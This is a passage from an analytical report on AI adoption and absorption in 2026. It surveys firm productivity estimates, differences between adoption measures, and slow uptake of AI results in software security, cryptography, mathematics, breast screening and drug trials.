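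The executives' forecasts deserve some trust, because those who predicted faster growth in their sales or staff generally saw it a year later. Firms have also become better at predicting whether they will use AI. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, found that just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. But predicting whether a firm will buy a tool is much easier than predicting how the tool will affect sales.

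### Larger gains in a survey of finance executives

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, at about the same time. On average, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 alone, about six times the gain that Yotzov and colleagues found over three years.

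The questions probably explain much of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. "Output per worker" can also include faster or better work that brings in no extra money. Baslandze and colleagues asked separately how AI had changed revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate a second measure:

implied productivity growth = growth in revenue due to AI − growth in employment due to AI

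By this measure, the gain in 2025 was only 0.6%. Suppose the lawyers at the law firm each save two hours a week and spend them checking leases more carefully. The finance director might reasonably report a 5% rise in output per lawyer, but if clients pay the same fees for the same number of leases, the implied gain is zero.

An implied gain of 0.6% in one year is still twice a gain of 0.29% over three years. The surveys' scales may explain some of the difference, because Baslandze and colleagues counted their highest answer as 15% and Yotzov and colleagues counted theirs as 7.5%. The finance executives may also have been keener on AI, since about a fifth of them came from supplementary lists, such as members of a professional association and Duke University alumni. Nationality explains little, because the American executives in the four-country survey also reported tiny gains.

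The surveys' results are closer for the typical firm than for the average. At least half of the finance executives reported no rise in output per worker, and at least three-quarters of their firms had no gain by the implied measure. In both surveys, a minority of firms accounted for nearly all of the average gain.

Baslandze and colleagues think reported gains exceed implied ones because revenue takes time to catch up, and they compare this to Solow's remark about computers. They point out that the executives expected an implied gain of 1.8% for 2026, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. But the 2026 figure is the same executives' forecast, so it shows only that they believe the revenue is coming. They could also be wrong about their current gains, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Actual revenue for 2026 should help show which explanation is right.

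Firms with at least 500 employees reported slightly bigger gains in output per worker than smaller firms (2.1% compared with 1.7%), and both groups expected about 3% in 2026. They differed more on jobs, with large firms expecting AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% in 2026 and smaller firms expecting almost no change. The median large firm planned to spend $300,000 on AI that year. The median smaller firm planned to spend $12,500, which is enough for some subscriptions but not for reorganising how the firm works.

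More than 40% of the firms had not invested in AI in 2025. Of these, 42% said the technology was too immature, 36% said their workers weren't trained to use it, and 36% had concerns about privacy. Managers therefore blame both the technology's limits and their organisations' lack of preparation. Their opinion of the technology deserves less weight than their opinion of their staff, because a firm that has never paid for AI may be judging it by an outdated free chatbot.

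### Effects that managers can't see

An executive who reports no effect from AI may be unable to detect one. If a law firm's output rises or falls by 10% a year with the property market, nobody there could pick out a 1% gain from AI in the accounts. Staff may also use AI without telling their managers, who then can't attribute any of the results to it.

Managers find it even harder to report capability that their firm has failed to use. The control group in Kim and colleagues' trial would have answered truthfully that they used AI, but they couldn't have listed the uses they had missed. The trial revealed these only because the other start-ups found more uses. Surveys are therefore good at showing how many firms use AI, when they started and what their managers think of it, but they can't measure a capability overhang, because a firm with a large overhang could give the same answers as a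 firm with none.

### How many American firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States varied widely in late 2025. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve (2026) note comparing three estimates made within a few weeks of each other. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, while a survey of workers found that 41% used generative AI in their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, which is the source of the American figures in *Firm Data on AI*, gave a figure of 78%.

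Brown points out that the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta Fed gives firms with more employees more weight. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but that one firm employs 55% of the workers, even if most of its workers have never used AI.

However, weighting by employment accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that it raised the Census figure only to 32%. Differences between the survey questions probably explain more of the gap. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of technologies and asked which ones they currently used, while the Census Bureau asks a yes-or-no question about AI use in the last two weeks. A list may remind an executive of a tool she had forgotten or didn't think of as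 AI.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", so a law firm that used AI only to chase unpaid bills could now answer yes. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and that the new question raised it to about 18%.

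Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the figures since that change rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at between 17% and 20% until early May, so most of the increase came after that. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October. Firms with one to four employees were at 23%, slightly ahead of those with five to nine.

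The next figures may be harder to interpret. Since 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI. A shop owner who drafts emails with a chatbot might hesitate to answer yes.

Private estimates are higher still. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with estimates from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which tracks business payments.

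| Source | What counts as using AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Use in producing goods or services in the last two weeks | Late 2025 | About 10% of firms |
| Census Bureau, new question | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% of firms |
| Ramp | Paying for an AI product during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% of businesses in its data |
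| Yotzov and colleagues, United States | Use of any technology on a list | November 2025 | 78%, weighted by employment |
| McKinsey | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents |

All of these figures measure adoption. People can cite 10% to argue that firms are slow or 90% to argue that they are fast, but neither figure shows whether firms have absorbed AI.

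The Census Bureau has also twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 94.6% said "no change" in the winter of 2023–24, and 95.7% said so two years later. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The share of firms using AI, as measured by the old question, rose from about 5% to about 10% in that time, but firms were no more likely to report an effect on jobs.

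### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official tax records of pay and hours, so they could study these outcomes without asking workers what AI had done. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including software development, law, accounting and teaching.

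The researchers compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't:

effect of AI = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

The estimated effect on pay is the difference between users' and non-users' pay growth after ChatGPT came out. If users' pay rose by 6% and non-users' by 5.5%, for example, the effect would be 0.5%. The actual estimates for both pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Even people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits earned no more as a result.

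How people worked had changed much more than their pay. In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained people to use them, 93% had used one, 28% did so daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. About 17% of users in workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere. This fits the idea that organisations affect how much people get out of the same tools. But promotion wasn't assigned to employers at random, and those that promoted AI may have had keener staff to begin with.

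Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. If those tasks were valuable, output may have risen without any effect on pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check, because their records of firms' finances ended in 2022. Comparing users with non-users would also miss anything that affected both groups equally, such as lower prices across a whole profession.

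The study is most useful for testing claims about lost jobs. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but workplaces that promoted chatbots did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did. The researchers revised and retitled the paper in March 2026, but the pay data still end in December 2024, before most firms had access to useful agents.

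### Which work people give to Claude

Records from an AI company show what people use AI for, which a yes-or-no survey can't. In the June 2026 report of its Economic Index, a series on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical jobs accounted for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of American employment. Physical work such as construction and food preparation made up a smaller share of Claude use than of employment. This supports the first half of the narrow AGI claim, because people rely on AI far more in one domain than in most others. The pattern may also reflect Claude's reputation as a good programmer, since people who want help with other work may choose a different AI.

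Use of Anthropic's website has become a little less concentrated. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of use in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Some programming moved to other Anthropic products over the same period, so part of the fall may be due to that move rather than to people using AI for a wider range of tasks.

The June report also comes closer than the executive surveys to measuring unused capability. For each occupation, Anthropic compared the share of tasks that a language model could do in theory, the share that people were already doing with Claude, and the share that users in that occupation said AI could do entirely on its own. The users' estimates were generally lower than the theoretical share but higher than the share already being done with Claude. If the users are right, part of the gap between theoretical and actual use is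 unused capability, and the rest comes from overestimating what AI can do.

This evidence has weaknesses. The 9,700 people in the survey were all fairly regular Claude users, and they may also do tasks with other AI models, which Anthropic can't see. Beginners' estimates of the share of their work that AI could do were about 10 percentage points higher than those of people with at least 15 years' experience. That could be because experts see problems beginners miss, or because senior jobs contain more work that AI can't do.

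Users were also much more positive than executives, with 86% saying AI made them faster. Both groups could be right, because an employee can be faster at several tasks without her firm selling any more. But Anthropic surveyed people who use Claude, and those who found it useless had probably already stopped using it.

### Surveys from the second half of 2026

Later surveys show a shift towards agents, mainly at large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. If small firms moved first because they had less to reorganise, one would expect the opposite, though large firms also have more departments that could be expanding their use.

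Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If these programs work well, firms have absorbed more of AI's programming ability than counts of public releases and new apps show. However, McKinsey advises companies on AI, and its respondents may be keener on AI than most managers.

Outside rich countries, AI use can also be widespread but limited. Nordqvist (2026), in *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*, reports on a survey of 1,666 firms by the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group. Of these firms, 71% used AI, but most of those were still experimenting with it or using it in limited ways. The survey focused on firms backed by private investors, which probably have more money and face more pressure to adopt AI than a typical local business.

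Anthropic is at the other extreme. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, making more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. However, fast-growing demand for Claude could have raised sales per salesperson anyway, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works.

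Even there, people couldn't keep up with what the agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week just to read all their agents' output. Some have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement and less on technical expertise.

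## Cases from security, mathematics and medicine

In 2026 AI found software flaws faster than people could fix them and settled two famous questions in mathematics. In a large trial, it also helped radiologists detect more breast cancers. People can't use these results as fast as AI produces them, but the reasons differ by field, and some of the delay is deliberate.

### Software flaws found and fixed

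In April 2026 Anthropic began letting about 50 organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in their own software. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress in security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depends on how fast they can verify, report and fix them.

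Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. The figures below for reports and fixes in May come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the later ones come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
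| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers raised the share of reported flaws they had fixed from 6% to 12%, but the number still unfixed tripled. Over that period, they received about 650 reports a month and fixed about 100.

These figures probably make maintainers look slower than they are. By convention, they have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and many of the November reports were less than 90 days old. Anthropic may also miss fixes that nobody announces. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those flaws may not be real.

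Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had reported only 9.8% of the findings to maintainers. By November, outside firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms didn't have enough people to report them.

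Companies fixed flaws much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process. This suggests that the organisation matters at least as much as the AI. The comparison is rough, though, because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix.

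Nearly all of these numbers come from a company that sells the AI. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Maintainers' records are therefore a useful check.

### False and genuine reports at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years. At first, the problem was false reports. In one week of December 2025, Stenberg (2025) and his colleagues received twelve reports through HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, and confirmed none of them. Several were junk, although good reports also arrived that week, some by email. The project had paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 genuine flaws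 since 2019, but Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 to discourage bad reports.

The false reports then almost disappeared, but the workload got worse, and by May Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his hours. Reports were by then arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and their quality was higher than ever (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

A good report takes longer to deal with than a bad one. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. He quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which a $315 AI scan produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

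AI is also better at finding mistakes in code than at judging whether they matter. In November, Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 security vulnerabilities to curl in one email. Stenberg and his team decided that five were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

In Anthropic's figures, the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, while the curl team confirmed 11%, but the two groups were counting different things. The firms' figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide aren't worth fixing as security problems. By a similar standard, 41 of the 45 curl reports, or 91%, identified something real. The curl team had also become stricter about what it would call a vulnerability. So the AI was about as good at finding defects as Anthropic claimed, but an experienced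 security engineer would not have reported most of the 45 to curl as vulnerabilities.

The curl team can't ignore minor reports, because reports of serious flaws are sometimes mixed in with them. In October it brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix 22 flaws. One was among the worst in years, and a researcher at Anthropic had found it with the same scanning service.

The team has adapted mainly by limiting what it takes on. It accepted no security reports in July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and knew of no harm from it, though he said it was too early to be sure. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

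### How a backlog grows

Early false reports overloaded curl without showing that AI was any good at security. The later, accurate ones are evidence of both overload and capability. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such an overload can grow. Suppose an imaginary project receives 100 reports a month and can fix 100. Reports then double every six months, while fixing capacity grows by 5% a month, which is fast for any team. The number waiting after *n* months is

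waiting = Σ (100 × 2^(*t*/6) − 100 × 1.05^*t*), added up from *t* = 1 to *n*

| Month | Reports arriving | Reports fixed | Reports waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 134 | 200 |
| 12 | 400 | 180 | 1,080 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 323 | 9,080 |

After a year, the project fixes 80% more each month than at the start but has a six-month backlog. Doubling every six months means growing by about 12% a month, so any team whose output grows more slowly will eventually fall behind. Real projects may do better than this one. In May, curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, a much slower increase.

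Filtering delays the backlog. If the project could discard half of the reports without any effort, it would keep up for ten months and have only about 30 waiting after a year. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried something similar. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Somebody still had to check the findings, but the maintainers no longer had to do it.

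AI could also write the repairs. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher who had measured how often AI-written security repairs work and found that half fail. Such repairs could still save time. Suppose a repair takes four hours by hand and checking an AI's attempt takes one. If half of the attempts work, the average time per repair falls to 1 + (50% × 4), or three hours, and the team can fix a third more flaws. In the example above, that would let the project keep up with its reports for about four months. It would help curl less, because curl's team spends most of its time deciding whether reported flaws are real.

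### Replacing weak cryptography

A maintainer can repair one program in a day, but replacing an encryption method means changing almost everything that uses it. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its new reason was that AI companies had told the government about weaknesses in methods now in use.

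Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They have kept the details secret, so outside experts can only guess which methods are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects experts' reactions, including several of these guesses.

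The companies made these discoveries within months. The NSA has estimated that a new kind of cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). In 2022 it aimed to finish the current move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035 (Nextgov, 2022, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*). An executive order has since moved the federal deadline to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Google is aiming for 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to take several years, now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

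The companies' new date suggests that much of the usual delay comes from giving the work low priority, at least at young firms with plenty of engineers. A government department may have equipment that can't be updated, and may not know everywhere it uses the old methods.

Some of the harm from delay is permanent. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If an office sends a secret in 2027 using weak encryption, switching to better encryption in 2030 won't protect that secret.

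Moving to the new standards too quickly is also risky, because researchers are using AI to test them too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the standards. The company found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. An organisation that rushed to build one of these methods permanently into its equipment could face the same problem again. Organisations may do better to invest in systems whose cryptography is easy to replace. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up but advised most users to take "a measured approach".

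### What a computer-checked proof settles

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians could use part of this result at once, because they had spent decades proving theorems that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if it is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a number *x* has

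error < √*x* × ln(*x*) ÷ 8π

for every *x* of at least 2,657. For a trillion, the error must be below about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the roughly 37.6 billion primes. Once the hypothesis had a proof, Schoenfeld's "if" disappeared, and nobody had to understand the new argument or change how they worked.

An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously (by stretching without tearing) also matches it smoothly (without creases). The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

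To use Lean, a user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in an unambiguous formal language. A small program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem as written is correct, regardless of how long the proof is or who or what produced it.

People still have to confirm that the theorem as written is the one they meant. Lean's standard library, for instance, defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0 so that every division has an answer. Someone who forgot this could write a formula that looked right but prove something other than what they intended. An expert therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

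Computer-checked proofs should save referees years of work on the hardest papers. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, that relied on huge computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check everything. An abridged version appeared in 2005 and the full proof in 2006, but Hales and his colleagues didn't finish a computer-checked version until 2014. If a proof has already been checked when it arrives, referees only have to judge whether the result is new, important and clearly explained.

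Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the argument over an earlier computer proof reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

In the 1970s Thurston proved theorem after theorem about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He came to believe that he had given them results without teaching them how he thought. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and other people developed them. An AI that produced proofs without explanations could drive mathematicians out of a field in the same way.

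Checking a proof can teach people why it works. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for volunteers to use Lean to check a theorem of his that he wasn't sure about. Within about six months they had verified the part that worried him most, and he said the work had shown him what made his proof succeed. But people wrote that Lean proof and questioned him along the way. If an AI writes one overnight, nobody gains the understanding that comes from writing it.

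How fast mathematicians absorb these proofs therefore depends on what they need them for. A researcher who only needs to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on it immediately. Learning why it's true, finding a shorter argument and teaching it to students may take years. That delay comes from the work of understanding the proof rather than from institutional approval. AI could shorten it by answering questions, but students would still have to understand the proof themselves.

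### Breast screening in Sweden and elsewhere

Medicine provides the best controlled evidence of the three fields. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Usually, two radiologists read only the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

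Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. That is 67 more cancers detected for every 1,000 women with cancer. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%, from 200 to 112 for every 100 women screened.

The trial began in 2021 and the interim results came out in 2023, but the researchers then had to wait for cancers that screening had missed to appear. Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and treating them does more harm than good. Cancers that appear between screenings tend to be more dangerous, so a fall in their number would be better evidence of a benefit. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

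Some screening programmes had started using AI long before these results. The Copenhagen region's programme began in late 2021, and Lauritzen and colleagues reported in 2024 that radiologists' reading workload there had fallen by about a third. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, published in 2025, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists who chose to use AI detected 17.6% more cancers. Britain moved more slowly, and in February 2025 its government announced another trial, with nearly 700,000 women. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so most of the labour saving wouldn't apply there.

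Another trial may still be useful, because hospitals use different scanners and software, and the sepsis prediction tool that failed in American hospitals shows why a maker's own tests aren't enough. But waiting also has drawbacks, especially where radiologists are scarce. After the Swedish results, it would be hard to justify keeping AI out of a similar programme until another long trial had finished. A region could instead introduce it in some clinics before others and compare them, gathering evidence while patients were already benefiting.

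### A drug trial that AI can't hurry

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The result was encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug works.

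In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Suppose it takes 18 months to recruit patients for a trial, 12 months to treat the last of them, 3 months to analyse the results and 10 months for regulators to review them, a total of 43 months. If AI halved the time for everything except the treatment, the total would fall to 27.5 months. If AI made everything else instantaneous, the trial would still take 12 months, because researchers can't find out how a patient's lungs are after a year of treatment until the year has passed.

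A reliable early sign of success, such as a blood test result, could shorten a trial's treatment period. AI might find one, but researchers would first have to follow patients for long enough to show that it predicted their outcomes. AI may help more by choosing better drugs to test. If twice as many of those drugs succeeded, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new medicines, even if each trial took as long as before.

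### Failures to adapt and deliberate safeguards

A delay is a safeguard if removing it would cause harm that even a well-run organisation couldn't avoid. It is a failure to adapt if more money, more people or better rules would shorten it safely. Most of these delays are partly a safeguard and partly a failure to adapt.

| Case | What limits absorption most | What would shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
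| Software flaws | Skilled labour to assess and repair | Paid maintainers and better-filtered reports |
| Cryptography | Old equipment and scattered responsibility | Inventories and systems that are easy to update |
| Proofs | The time people need to understand them | Good explanations and teaching |
| Breast screening | Follow-up of patients and local approval | Wider acceptance of evidence from elsewhere |
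| New drugs | The pace of the disease and regulation | Reliable early signs of success |

The backlog of software flaws is the clearest failure, though mostly not the maintainers' fault. Companies that depend on curl could pay for more people to maintain it. Stenberg kept supporting paying customers during the July break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. The 90-day period before a flaw is published is a safeguard, because it gives maintainers time to act before attackers learn the details. Having a person check AI repairs is also a safeguard while half of those repairs fail.

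The delay in replacing cryptography is also largely a failure, since the NSA was planning the change four years before its December warning. But testing the new standards thoroughly before relying on them is a safeguard, and Anthropic's latest results strengthen the case for it.

Phase 3 trials are a safeguard whose length depends mainly on biology. If regulators dropped them, companies could sell drugs sooner, but doctors wouldn't know which ones worked. For many mathematicians, understanding is the purpose of the work, so taking a long time to reach it is neither a failure nor a safeguard.

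Clinical trials are a good safeguard, but they can be too slow for a technology that changes quickly. The software in the Swedish trial was almost five years old when the full results came out, and its makers could have replaced it several times by then. If every new version needed its own five-year trial, hospitals would always be using outdated AI. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical AI get some updates approved in advance if they specify what will change and how they will test it.
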